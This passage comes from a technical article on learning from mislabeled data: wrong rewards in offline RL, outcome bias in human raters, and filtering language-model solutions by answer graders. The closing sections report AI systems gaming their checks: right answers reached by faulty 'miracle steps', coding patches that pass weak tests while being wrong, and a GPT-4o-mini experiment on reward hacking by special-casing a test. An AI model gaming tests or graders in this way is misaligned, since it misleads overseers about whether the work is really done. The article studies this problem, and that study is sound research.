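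The theorem also explains the failures. Data from many different policies contain many ways to survive, some of them poor, so the learner needs the reward to choose between them. On the hopper's mixed training data, ATAC scored 102 with the true reward and 48 with the negated one. The simulated cheetah never falls and every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. With the wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI did no better than cloning on most of the cheetah datasets. Li and colleagues also warn that the bias can conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

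The reported scores make training on wrong rewards look better than it would be in practice, because the true reward still had a small part in choosing the policy. For each dataset and reward, most algorithms were run with up to four settings and the one with the best true score was kept, which someone with only the wrong reward could not do.

### What carries over to weighted imitation

If every reward is zero, every action value is zero, every advantage is zero and every exponential weight is exp(0) = 1. The learner is then doing plain cloning. (A filter that keeps only positive advantages is less predictable here, because the critic's tiny errors decide what passes.)

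A constant nonzero reward gives the same result as a reward of zero only if all attempts last equally long. With a reward of 1 per step, the hopper's total is higher the longer it stays upright, while with −1 per step it is higher the sooner the hopper falls.

Random rewards average out to a constant if the critic has enough data. If the critic fits them too closely, the weights become random. In the shuffling test by Tang and colleagues, random weights left the learner about as good as cloning. Negated rewards give worse actions higher weights. In the mug example with the rim and handle grips, exponential weights with β = 0.1 and reversed advantages make the policy choose the rim grip in 99% of tries, and the success rate drops from 50% to 40%.

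Implicit Q-Learning is a weighted-imitation method, so its row in the table should show these effects, but the wrong rewards weren't the only change in the experiment. For the hopper and the two-legged walker, Li and colleagues also removed the recorded falls from the data whenever they used a wrong reward. They tested the true reward with the falls removed as well. Averaged over the ten datasets for these two bodies, Implicit Q-Learning scored 71 with the true reward and the falls, 33 with the true reward and no falls, and 45 to 49 with the wrong rewards and no falls. Most of the drop therefore can't come from the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable when no attempt has a marked end.

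The cheetah gives a cleaner test because there were no falls to remove. Over its five datasets, Implicit Q-Learning averaged 61 with the true reward, 49 with random rewards, 45 with zeros and 36 with negated rewards, while cloning averaged 48. The average-weight identity predicts this pattern. On the cheetah's mixed training data, negated rewards lowered the score to 18, below cloning at 36 and the average recorded attempt at 27. On expert data, the learner still scored 89 because even the worst recorded actions were good.

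In the robot-arm tasks, random rewards can systematically favour failure. On a peg-insertion task, Implicit Q-Learning succeeded 60% of the time with the true reward, 61% with zeros, 34% with random rewards and 11% with negated ones. Cloning succeeded 58% of the time. A successful attempt ends as soon as the peg is in, while a failed one runs for 500 steps. The random and negated rewards are never below zero, so failed attempts accumulate more reward and the weights favour them. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 83% to 92% with the wrong ones.

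The survival instinct carries over only partly to weighted imitation. Copying recorded actions protects the learner if all of them were good, but weighted imitation isn't trained to stay within the recorded data over the long run, and a sequence of recorded actions can still end in a fall. On the half-trained hopper data with zero rewards, ATAC stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, while Implicit Q-Learning lasted 539 steps and cloning 541.

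Weighted imitation compares better when only some of the records are wrong. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) randomly altered recorded states, actions, rewards and next states. Implicit Q-Learning was more robust than EDAC and MSG, which learn values with groups of critics, although it performed poorly when the next states were wrong. Copying recorded actions seemed to matter more for its robustness than the expectile loss did. Cloning lost only 0.4% on average, but it doesn't use rewards or next states, so two of the four alterations couldn't affect it.

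### Giving suspect examples less weight

Some methods try to limit the influence of wrong labels without knowing which ones are wrong. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, do this when they train the critic. Each example's squared error is divided by

σ² = max(1, uncertainty/α),

where α is a setting that the engineer chooses. The uncertainty of an example is how far two critics could disagree about it while agreeing closely on the rest of the data. It is high for unusual examples, where no neighbours can outvote a wrong label.

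Suppose a critic predicts the reward as w times some feature x of the action, and the true w is 1. The data contain 100 examples with x = 0.1 and correct labels, and one example with x = 1 whose label is 0 instead of 1. Ordinary least squares gives w = 0.5, so one wrong label has halved the estimate. With α at about 0.095, the formula keeps the 100 examples at full weight and reduces the weight of the mislabeled one to a tenth, which gives w = 0.91. If that label had been correct, the same formula would still have greatly reduced the weight of the most informative example in the data.

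Each example's uncertainty depends on the weights of all the others, so the method starts with equal weights and recalculates them until they settle. Where examples have lower weights, the critic is less certain, so the method is more pessimistic and subtracts a larger penalty from its estimates.

Ye and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount of the order

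H · √(ln N / (C·n)) + ζ / (C·n).

Here n is the number of attempts, H is the number of steps in each, N measures how many different critics the model can represent, and C measures how evenly the data cover the possibilities. ζ is the total corruption across all records. The first term would be present even with clean data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The second depends on the corruption per attempt, ζ/n, so it doesn't shrink if a fixed share of labels is wrong. For a standard class of linear problems, the paper proves that no algorithm can do better than this order.

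In the slippery-grip example, the program inflates half of the records by 0.45 on average, so ζ/n is 0.225. With two equally common grips, C is 0.5, and the second term is 0.45, ignoring constants. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out the worst result in the earlier table, where the sharpest filter lost 0.40 by choosing the slippery grip. Such a guarantee helps when the corruption is small or thinly spread, but corruption from a faulty labelling program usually isn't.

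The theorem also requires the engineer to know ζ, so the researchers tuned α instead. They altered either the rewards or the recorded state changes in D4RL data for three simulated bodies, at random or adversarially, and compared their method with three value-learning algorithms over ten random seeds. Its average return was 2,213, versus 1,084 for MSG, the same algorithm without the weights. About two thirds of that gain came from the cheetah, whose returns are on a larger scale.

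On the cheetah, adversarial changes to the rewards did far more damage than random ones. With random changes, the weighted method scored 7,300, and two of the algorithms without such weights scored 7,128 and 7,358. With adversarial changes, the weighted method fell to 1,017 and the other two scored below zero, so the weights reduced the damage but left most of it. Random changes were harmful on the walker, where the same two algorithms scored about −4 and the weighted method scored 2,190.

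Tests from 2025 suggest that the problem is still open. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even algorithms designed for corrupted data fail when the recorded observations are wrong or several kinds of error occur together. Xu and Chen improved Implicit Q-Learning and a robust version of it with a training procedure that prefers solutions where small changes to the network's parameters hardly affect the loss. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that start from recordings and then practise. Corrupted data made the policy heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme actions became too likely, and made practice less efficient. He, Ye and colleagues counter this with inverse probability weighting.

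### When a benchmark can reveal a bad reward

Both of those tests use D4RL, as Ye and colleagues did, and on some D4RL data the reward hardly matters. Implicit Q-Learning scored 111 on the walker's expert data with the true reward and 108 with the negated one. With so small a difference, that dataset can't show whether a subtler fault in the reward did any harm, and a good score there with corrupted rewards is little evidence that a method is robust to them.

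To measure how much the result depends on the reward, Li and colleagues propose training the same algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards and taking the worst of the three results. They estimate the bias of the data as the best achievable return divided by the gap between that return and the worst result. If 100 is the best achievable score, ATAC gives a bias of about 12 for the half-trained hopper data and 1.7 for the cheetah's mixture of half-trained and expert data, so only the cheetah result depends much on the reward.

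The comparison with cloning is just as useful for weighted imitation. On that second dataset, Implicit Q-Learning scored 95 with the true reward and 38 with the negated reward, while cloning scored 68. A policy can score well above or below cloning there, so the comparison can show whether a reward helps or harms. Every run needs the same data processing, or an effect like that of the missing falls will look like an effect of the reward.

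None of this works if the benchmark scores the finished policy with the faulty labels. The program that counts slipping mugs as successes gives a 95% success rate to the robot that always uses the slippery grip and 90% to the one that always uses the secure grip.

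## How people grade and copy decisions by their results

The most damaging label errors favour some actions over others. One such error is what psychologists call outcome bias, where people rate a decision higher because it happened to turn out well. If an engineer asks people to score recorded decisions to avoid the luck in the returns, the scores may still reflect some of that luck.

### An operation that kills 8% of patients

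In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which people rated decisions knowing everything the decision-maker had known, and also how the decision turned out. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead with the operation.

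Twenty students rated this and 14 other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student saw the physician's decision twice, far apart in the list, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. Its average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, students rated the version with the good outcome 0.70 higher on average. They gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time. Many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it, so this design probably understates the bias.

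Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, but all seven showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successful versions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

In the second experiment, 41 students rated how much each argument mattered, to test whether a death biases people by making the arguments against operating stand out. After a good result, the students gave more weight to the arguments for the decision when a physician had made it, but not when the patient had. The bias appeared in both cases, so the change in weight explains only part of it.

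In the third experiment, 40 people used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate choices between gambles. A fair roulette wheel settled each gamble, so the person choosing could not have had information that the raters lacked.

| Gamble chosen | Alternative | Rating after a win | Rating after a loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300 | A sure $200 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 14.0 |
| 50% chance of $200 | A sure $100 | 3.0 | −8.9 | 11.9 |
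| 20% chance of $300 | 25% chance of $200 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 10% chance of $200 | A sure $20 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 6.3 |

The gap is widest where a win was most likely, although the gambles differ in other ways too. Ratings also depended on what a gamble would have paid when the man turned it down. A man who took the sure $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

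A physician whose patient dies may have operated badly, so in their fourth experiment Baron and Hershey told 29 students that hospital staff carried out every operation and that the physician knew nothing the students didn't. They also asked the students to predict each physician's competence, and they excluded the ratings of anyone who thought that results should count. Good results still raised the ratings, by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale for decisions and 3.4 points on a 100-point scale for competence. These effects are small, but if a dataset weighted each operator's recordings by a competence score, an error in that score would affect the weight of every recording by that operator.

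In the fifth experiment, each of 111 students saw only one set of results. Another student draws a card from one of two decks, and both students win $20 if it is red. One deck is half red and half black, and the other is a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. In one condition, she draws from the mystery deck first and then switches to the other deck. Switching makes sense if her first card was black, but it is a mistake if the card was red. If every mix is equally likely beforehand, a red card raises the chance of drawing another from the mystery deck to two in three.

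Of the students who saw her win both times, 13 became more willing to let her choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of those who saw her lose both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. They put more trust in the student who had decided worse.

### The replication with 692 people

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans, then repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version of it and had to answer questions correctly about the 8% risk and the result before rating the decision.

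| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The effect size d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings were normally distributed, a d of 1.10 would mean that 78% of the time, a random person who read about a success gives a higher rating than a random person who read about a failure.

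The replication is strong evidence that results change ratings, but weaker evidence that people do this against their own principles. When asked whether the result should count, participants gave an average answer above 4 out of 5, and only 44 people said that it shouldn't. Among those 44, d was 0.64, with a reported range of 0.21 to 1.08. Participants also answered this question after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending what they had just done.

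Some of the large effect may therefore come from a considered but mistaken view of how to grade decisions. Clear instructions might change that view, but the 1988 study suggests they wouldn't be enough, since most of the students asked already agreed that results should not count.

### Coaches and footballers

Ratings of imaginary patients cost the rater nothing. Professional coaches lose games when they judge badly, and they show a similar bias.

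Losing a basketball game by one point is nearly the same evidence about a team as winning by one point. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that coaches are more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow, when they should have expected to lose, or when the cause was beyond the team's control. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a loss, using data from over 20,000 games. The economists' university, BYU, reports in *Moral victories might spare you losing again* that these hasty changes lose each team about one extra game per season.

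An earlier version by Lefgren and colleagues covered American football, where coaches revised the attack even when the defence was to blame. *Replication* (2023) reports the pattern again in men's professional basketball, and also finds it in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although it has weakened over time in some cases. Coaches may sometimes change the line-up to please owners who judge by results, but that would still be outcome bias, with the owner as the rater.

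The economists Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page found a cleaner case of luck in football (soccer). They collected 2,387 shots that hit a goalpost and went in, and 10,679 that hit one and bounced away. As they explain in The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*, they compared scoring shots with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. According to University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page works, the two groups of players did not differ in average performance. But the scorers got higher match ratings from journalists and fans, and their managers gave them more playing time in the next match.

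A journalist could defend the higher rating, because the goal did help the team. The extra playing time is harder to defend, since playing time should depend on how well the player will do next. The effect was larger for up-and-coming players than for established ones. It makes sense to learn more from each match about a little-known player, but how a shot rebounds off the post reveals almost nothing about a player's ability.

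### When the result is fair evidence

Results are sometimes the best evidence a rater has. Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the rater knows and what both know. In their experiments the decision-maker had no private information, so the result could not help raters judge the decision. Outside the laboratory, a rater often knows less than the person who decided, and the result is then a clue to what that person knew.

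Suppose half of all physicians check a patient's heart carefully before recommending the operation, and 4% of their patients die. The other half don't check, and 12% of their patients die. A rater who can't see whether a physician checked should start at even odds. After a death, the chance that the physician didn't check rises to 12/(12 + 4), or 75%. After a success, it falls only to 48%. The rater is therefore right to mark a physician down after a death, but wrong to mark one up a lot after a success. If the rater already knows that the physician checked, neither result should change the rating.

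Results are also fair evidence when nobody knows the odds and similar decisions will come up again, as with the mystery deck. The rater learns about the option from the result and can use that in the next choice. With an ordinary deck, everyone already knows the mix, so one draw adds no information about the odds.

People may give a result too much weight even when it is relevant, as Baron and Hershey suspected. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports experiments in which people underestimated chance and too readily attributed success and failure to skill or effort.

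A good result can be fair evidence about the decision-maker and still mislead a learner. When a robot operator's risky grip works, a rater may rightly infer that the operator had felt that the mug was dry. But a learner that can't feel the mug will copy the highly rated grip on wet mugs too.

### What biased ratings do to the copied policy

Suppose a person's rating of one recorded attempt is

rating = q + b · S,

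where q is what the decision alone deserves, S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and b is the size of the bias. In the replication, b was 1.36 for the physician's decision and 0.86 for the patient's, or about 1.1 overall. If action a succeeds with probability p(a), its average rating over many copies is

q(a) + b · p(a).

Like other errors that favour particular actions, the second term doesn't average out. A worse action overtakes a better one when b times its lead in success rate is larger than its deficit in quality. (The replication had no version without a result, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. That makes no difference here, because adding the same constant to every rating leaves the ranking unchanged.)

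The bias is harmless when the better action also succeeds more often. In the mug example, the handle grip succeeds 80% of the time and the rim grip 40%, so a bias of 1.1 adds 0.44 points to the handle's lead. Outcome bias would even help a rater who couldn't tell the two grips apart.

It does harm when the success rate hides the size of the losses. Suppose a reckless action wins 1 in 95% of attempts and loses 50 in the rest. Its average payoff is

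0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55.

A cautious action scores 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.6. If raters count any win as a success, the bias favours the reckless action by 1.1 × 0.35, or about 0.39 points. Whether this reverses the ranking depends on how well the rater understands the rare loss. In the next table, both actions are equally common and the learner uses exponential weights on each action's average rating, with β = 0.5.

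| Cautious action's lead in q | Reckless share, unbiased ratings | Reckless share, b = 1.1 | Average payoff, unbiased | Average payoff, b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 points | 35% | 54% | −0.16 | −0.57 |
| None | 50% | 68% | −0.48 | −0.87 |

Plain cloning averages −0.48. With raters who fully grasp the loss, the bias costs almost nothing. With raters who grasp it only slightly, weighting beats cloning if their ratings are unbiased and does worse than cloning if they are biased. Such raters may be common, because anyone who learns the odds by watching has an even chance of seeing 13 attempts in a row without a single loss. (Weighting each attempt by its own rating softens the effect a little, since the variance bonus goes to the cautious action, whose successes are less regular.)

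The formula treats every failure alike. If a rater's reaction were instead proportional to the payoff, the average rating would be q plus b times the average payoff, and the loss of 50 would count in full. A rating scale with a minimum makes this impossible. Suppose a rater gives 2 to every win, 0 to every attempt with no payoff, and the minimum of −3 to the loss of 50. The reckless action still averages 1.75, compared with 1.2 for the cautious one.

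Sharp selection also enlarges the bias within a single kind of decision. At β = 0.5, the 1.36 gap in the physician's ratings would give the decision to operate about 15 times as much weight when the patient lived as when he died, so the learner would train almost entirely on patients who survived.

### Copying people who did well

People often copy whoever did best without grading the decisions themselves, which is a human version of filtering by return. Economists and psychologists have tested this directly.

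Offerman and Schotter (2007), in *Imitation and luck*, gave people a risky decision whose result depended partly on luck. Before choosing, participants could look at earlier participants who had faced the same problem, ranked by success. They mostly looked up and imitated lucky risk-takers, although they could have used the other records to work out a good answer.

The second experiment used the takeover game. In its usual version, a firm is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner and 50% more to a bidder. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any offer that is at least that high. A firm bought for 60 is therefore worth 30 to the owner on average and 45 to the bidder, who loses 15 on average. The best offer is zero, but the most successful bidders in a crowd will be people who offered a lot and happened to meet a valuable firm. Imitating the most successful bidders pushed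 people towards risk, which made them overbid even more in this version but helped in another, where people tend to offer too little. In the 2009 journal version, Offerman and Schotter conclude that imitating the best describes people's behaviour well, even though it was not optimal in any of the tasks.

In *When Imitating Successful Others Fails* (Van Tilburg and Mahadevan, 2019), people chose six times in a row between a sure $1.10 and an even chance of $2 or nothing, which averages $1.00. Someone who always takes the sure money earns $6.60, but the top earner in a large group will usually be a gambler who got lucky.

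In the first experiment, 96 people each saw the record of one supposed earlier participant. Two of the three records showed the same strategy of five gambles and one safe choice, but with earnings of $11.10 in one and $1.10 in the other. People who saw the lucky record then gambled 2.56 times out of six on average, compared with 1.33 times for those who saw the unlucky one. Both records were visible in full, so only luck can explain the difference.

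The second experiment let people choose whose record to see. Most picked an average earner (56%), but three times as many picked the top earner (33%) as the bottom one (11%). Those who looked at the top earner's record gambled 3.22 times on average, compared with 1.89 for people who saw no record. They may have been keener on risk to begin with, since they chose which record to see, but the first experiment assigned records at random and found the same effect. The third experiment offered 381 people a choice of 28 records or none. Of those who looked at one, 37% chose the most successful. Making the stakes ten times larger did not significantly change what people did.

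The cost in these experiments was small. Each gamble gives up 10 cents on average, so the people who viewed the top earner had expected earnings of $6.28 instead of $6.41. Van Tilburg and Mahadevan point out that copying winners lowers the average payoff only to the extent that the risky option is worse. Copying an action like the reckless one above would lower it drastically.

Some trading platforms automate this habit. A user picks a trader from a ranking, and the platform repeats that trader's investments with the user's money. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) examined four platforms and found that the most popular 5% of copied traders accounted for between 61% and 93% of all copying. Weights this concentrated leave an effective sample of very few traders.

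The researchers also ran a laboratory market with 176 students. The students first chose among lotteries, which revealed their taste for risk, and then invested in one of four assets. By the researchers' calculations, only someone who enjoys risk should buy the riskiest asset, and only 3 students had chosen a lottery that suggested they did. In a second round, one group repeated the task, another first saw a ranking of earlier investors with their assets and profits, and a third saw the ranking and could also copy someone on it.

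| Group in the second round | Share choosing the riskiest asset |
|---|---|
| No ranking | 32.5% |
| Ranking only | 48% |
| Ranking and copy button | 65% |

The last figure counts copiers by the asset their chosen investor had held in the first round. Seventeen of the 48 people with the button copied someone, and 12 of them chose the top earner. Almost a third of that group never looked beyond the five best results, so they saw no one who had lost money on the riskiest asset. People who had made more cautious lottery choices were more likely to copy, although this link was statistically weak in some versions of the analysis.

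The group with the copy button nevertheless earned the most on average. The top-ranked investor, whom most copiers followed, unexpectedly switched to a moderate asset in the second round and did well with it. Apesteguia and colleagues rightly don't count this in favour of copying, because judging the copiers by one lucky result would itself be outcome bias. In weighted imitation, a learner trained on the recording gets the choice that topped the ranking, whereas someone who copies a person gets whatever that person does next, which may be more sensible.

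### What reduces the bias

Hiding the result from raters sets b to zero, because they can't react to what they don't know. Their ratings then depend only on how well they judge the decision itself. Scientific peer review has a similar problem. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers received two versions of the same manuscript, identical except that one reported a positive result, and more reviewers recommended publishing that one. Registered Reports offer a similar remedy by having journals judge a study's methods before the results exist.

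Hiding the result also discards evidence that a less informed rater could use. In the example of the physicians who do or don't check the heart, blind ratings would be the same for both groups. It is better for people to rate the decision first and for a program to record the result separately. The engineer can then average the results over many copies of the same action, keeping the size of each payoff. For the reckless action, it takes roughly 200 copies before the average payoff lies two standard errors below zero. When an action has only a handful of copies, the engineer has to rely mostly on the blind rating, and one rater who knows about the rare loss is more useful than any number of raters who have only watched.

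A gentler measure is to have people think about the decision before they grade it. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and others in which the bias shrank when people's attention was first drawn to the decision-maker's intentions. Baron and Hershey similarly advise reviewing a decision from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time.

Showing both results side by side may also help. In 1988, when each student rated both versions of the physician's decision, the ratings differed by 0.90 points. In 2023, when each person saw only one version, they differed by 1.36 points on the same scale. For the patient's decision, the gaps were 0.25 in 1988 and 0.86 in 2023. This comparison only suggests that pairing works, because the studies differed in much else, including who took part, and the 1988 estimates are rough because they come from 20 students. Pairing would be easy to try on recordings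 by showing a rater one success and one failure of the same action and asking for a single grade.

An engineer can also estimate b and subtract it from every success. Estimating b requires pairs of recordings that match in everything except the result, like the shots off the goalpost. The correction will be imperfect, because b differed between the physician and the patient, and in the roulette gambles it ranged from 6 to 14 points on the same scale.

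None of these experiments involved people labeling demonstrations for a learning program, so applying the findings to training data is an inference. The size of the bias in that setting probably depends on what labelers are asked. Outcome bias doesn't arise when they are asked whether a robot lifted a mug, because they should report the result, but labelers asked how good the robot's grip was have the same task as the students who rated the physician.

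## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning in language models

When developers train a language model on mathematics or programming, a program usually grades the solutions by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running tests on the code. In rejection sampling with fine-tuning, the model writes many solutions to each problem, and developers train it on those the grader accepts. This is filtered imitation in which the model supplies its own demonstrations. Developers often repeat the process with solutions from the newly trained model.

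The method avoids most of the trouble with luck, because chance plays no part in what follows a token. A solution with nonsensical reasoning but the right final answer will pass the grader every time, so rescoring can't expose it. The remaining danger is therefore label error, and Russo's guarantee covers only the chance of satisfying the grader.

### Guesses among the accepted answers

Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of four-option questions by sound reasoning, and on the other 60% it picks an option at random and writes plausible filler before it. A quarter of the guesses are right, so the model answers 40% + 15% = 55% of the questions correctly. If every solution with a correct final answer is accepted, 15 out of 55 accepted solutions, or about 27%, are guesses.

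The share of guesses rises if developers let the model try each question several times and keep one accepted solution per question to get an example for every question.

| Attempts per question | Questions with an accepted solution | Guesses among the kept solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 27% |
| 4 | 81% | 51% |
| 16 | 99% | 60% |

With 16 attempts, nearly every question has an accepted solution, including questions the model can't solve. Keeping every accepted solution, instead of one per question, would hold the share of guesses at about 27%.

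When the model can only guess at a question, the accepted guesses all name the right option. The average-weight identity therefore implies that a model that copies them exactly will always choose that option, with the filler still in front. Its score on the training questions rises to nearly 100% because it has memorised their answers, while its score on new questions stays at 55%.

Filtering works much better when the model can solve every question but doesn't always do so. If it reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts at each question and guesses in the rest, 73% of the accepted solutions are sound. Copying them raises the share of sound reasoning to 73%, and a second round raises it to 91%. The filter therefore favours sound reasoning on questions where the model sometimes produces it, and the problem comes from questions that are too hard for the model.

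### How often the reasoning is wrong in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early measurement of how often a language model reaches right answers through faulty reasoning. It tested versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. One version was trained to imitate solutions that people had written. Another started with five worked examples in its prompt and was then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. For each model, human raters read solutions with right answers to 200 problems and marked the first major mistake in each, if there was one.

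A model trained to imitate people and a model trained to imitate its own outputs got similar shares of final answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among correct answers, the reasoning was flawed in 11.4% of cases for the model that imitated people and 19.8% for the model that imitated itself. These ratings were noisy. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if reasoning counts as flawed only when both raters objected, and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough.

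The experiment doesn't show that filtering by answer made the reasoning worse, because nobody rated the second model's reasoning before it began to imitate its own answers. The only before-and-after comparison is for a model that had already learned from human solutions and then imitated its own correct answers. Its rate of flawed reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is within the noise.

School problems are a mild test for faulty reasoning, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked solutions by hand on three sets of problems, from school competitions up to olympiad level. The share of false positives, meaning right answers with flawed reasoning, rose with difficulty. It was also higher for general-purpose models than for models specialised in mathematics,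 and a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general one with 70 billion.

The flaws in their examples vary. One model described seven steps for counting pairs of subsets, carried out none of them and wrote the correct answer, 245. Another needed the whole-number part of a sum that is about 3.85. It calculated the sum as 3.32, which still gave the correct answer, 3. Copying the second solution would probably do little harm because the method was right, but copying the first would teach the model to list steps and then produce a number without carrying them out.

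In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

One study sorted 131 false positives into six kinds. These include dividing by a quantity without checking that it isn't zero, testing a rule on a few cases and declaring it general, and "miracle steps", where the right expression suddenly appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

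The model scored much lower when its reasoning also had to be sound. It made 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of the problems, but by sound reasoning on only 26.7%. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries on about 64% of such problems.

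Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the problem set, whereas 64 random guesses would include it for 6% of AIME problems. This suggests that the model was not guessing at random. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had seen some of these problems and their answers in its earlier training, so a failing derivation could end in a remembered answer. They acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation.

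Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with unsound reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with unsound reasoning. The researchers had picked problems on which every correct answer from their small model had unsound reasoning, so these rates are not typical.

Studies also define faulty reasoning differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues let their raters ignore minor mistakes that didn't affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues counted them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a model judge that marks a solution as flawed if any step is invalid, including an arithmetic error. The rates these studies report therefore can't be compared directly.

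### Code that passes weak tests

For programming tasks, the grader is a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from real Python projects. An AI agent reads a description of a fault and writes a code change (a patch). The task counts as solved if the patch passes the tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the fault. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly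 wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong.

One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a program that reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch disabled the check in the mode where the false report appeared, so the program then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write tests for the parts of the code that the original tests missed. They also generated deliberately wrong patches that passed, then wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

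The true rate is uncertain because the 11% and 20% figures come from different agents and different tests, and because a strengthened test can reject a correct patch that solves the problem in an unexpected way. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent such rejections by loosening tests that were too closely tied to the developers' fix.

Some of these errors are systematic, so more data wouldn't remove them. In one task, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. Neither study trained a model on the accepted patches, so it is an inference that a model trained to imitate them would also leave out the conversion.

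### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) found that even a perfect grader doesn't fully prevent reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. In their coding tasks, the model could see the tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for its input, which counted as a hack.

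The experiment had three steps:

- GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It hacked 28% of the time.
- The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, had a model judge remove any remaining hacks, and inspected the data by hand. This left 146 examples.
- They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

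On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model, although it had never trained on a hack. The hack rate fell when the system prompt was left in during training.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. This reasoning mentioned the tests in 50% of the training examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered working around the wrong test, then decided to write the correct logic first. The filter checked only the final code, so the reasoning about cheating stayed in the training data.

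The average-weight identity doesn't predict this result. No recorded solution contained a hack, so a learner that copied the data exactly would never hack. A network trained on 146 examples copies inexactly, and this one seems to have learned to think about the tests more readily than it learned to ignore the incorrect test. One reader guessed that much longer training would bring the hack rate back down.

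Russo's guarantee doesn't rule out the result either, because the recorded behaviour came from the model under a prompt that encouraged cheating. A learner can improve on that behaviour and still be worse than the model was without the prompt.

When the post appeared, one reader doubted that the labels were perfect, since a language model had judged them. The lead researcher replied that she had looked through many of the examples and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader objected to the claim that training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks alone, saying the comparison was uneven because the model trained on hacks had kept the system prompt. This objection seems right, but it does not undermine the main result.

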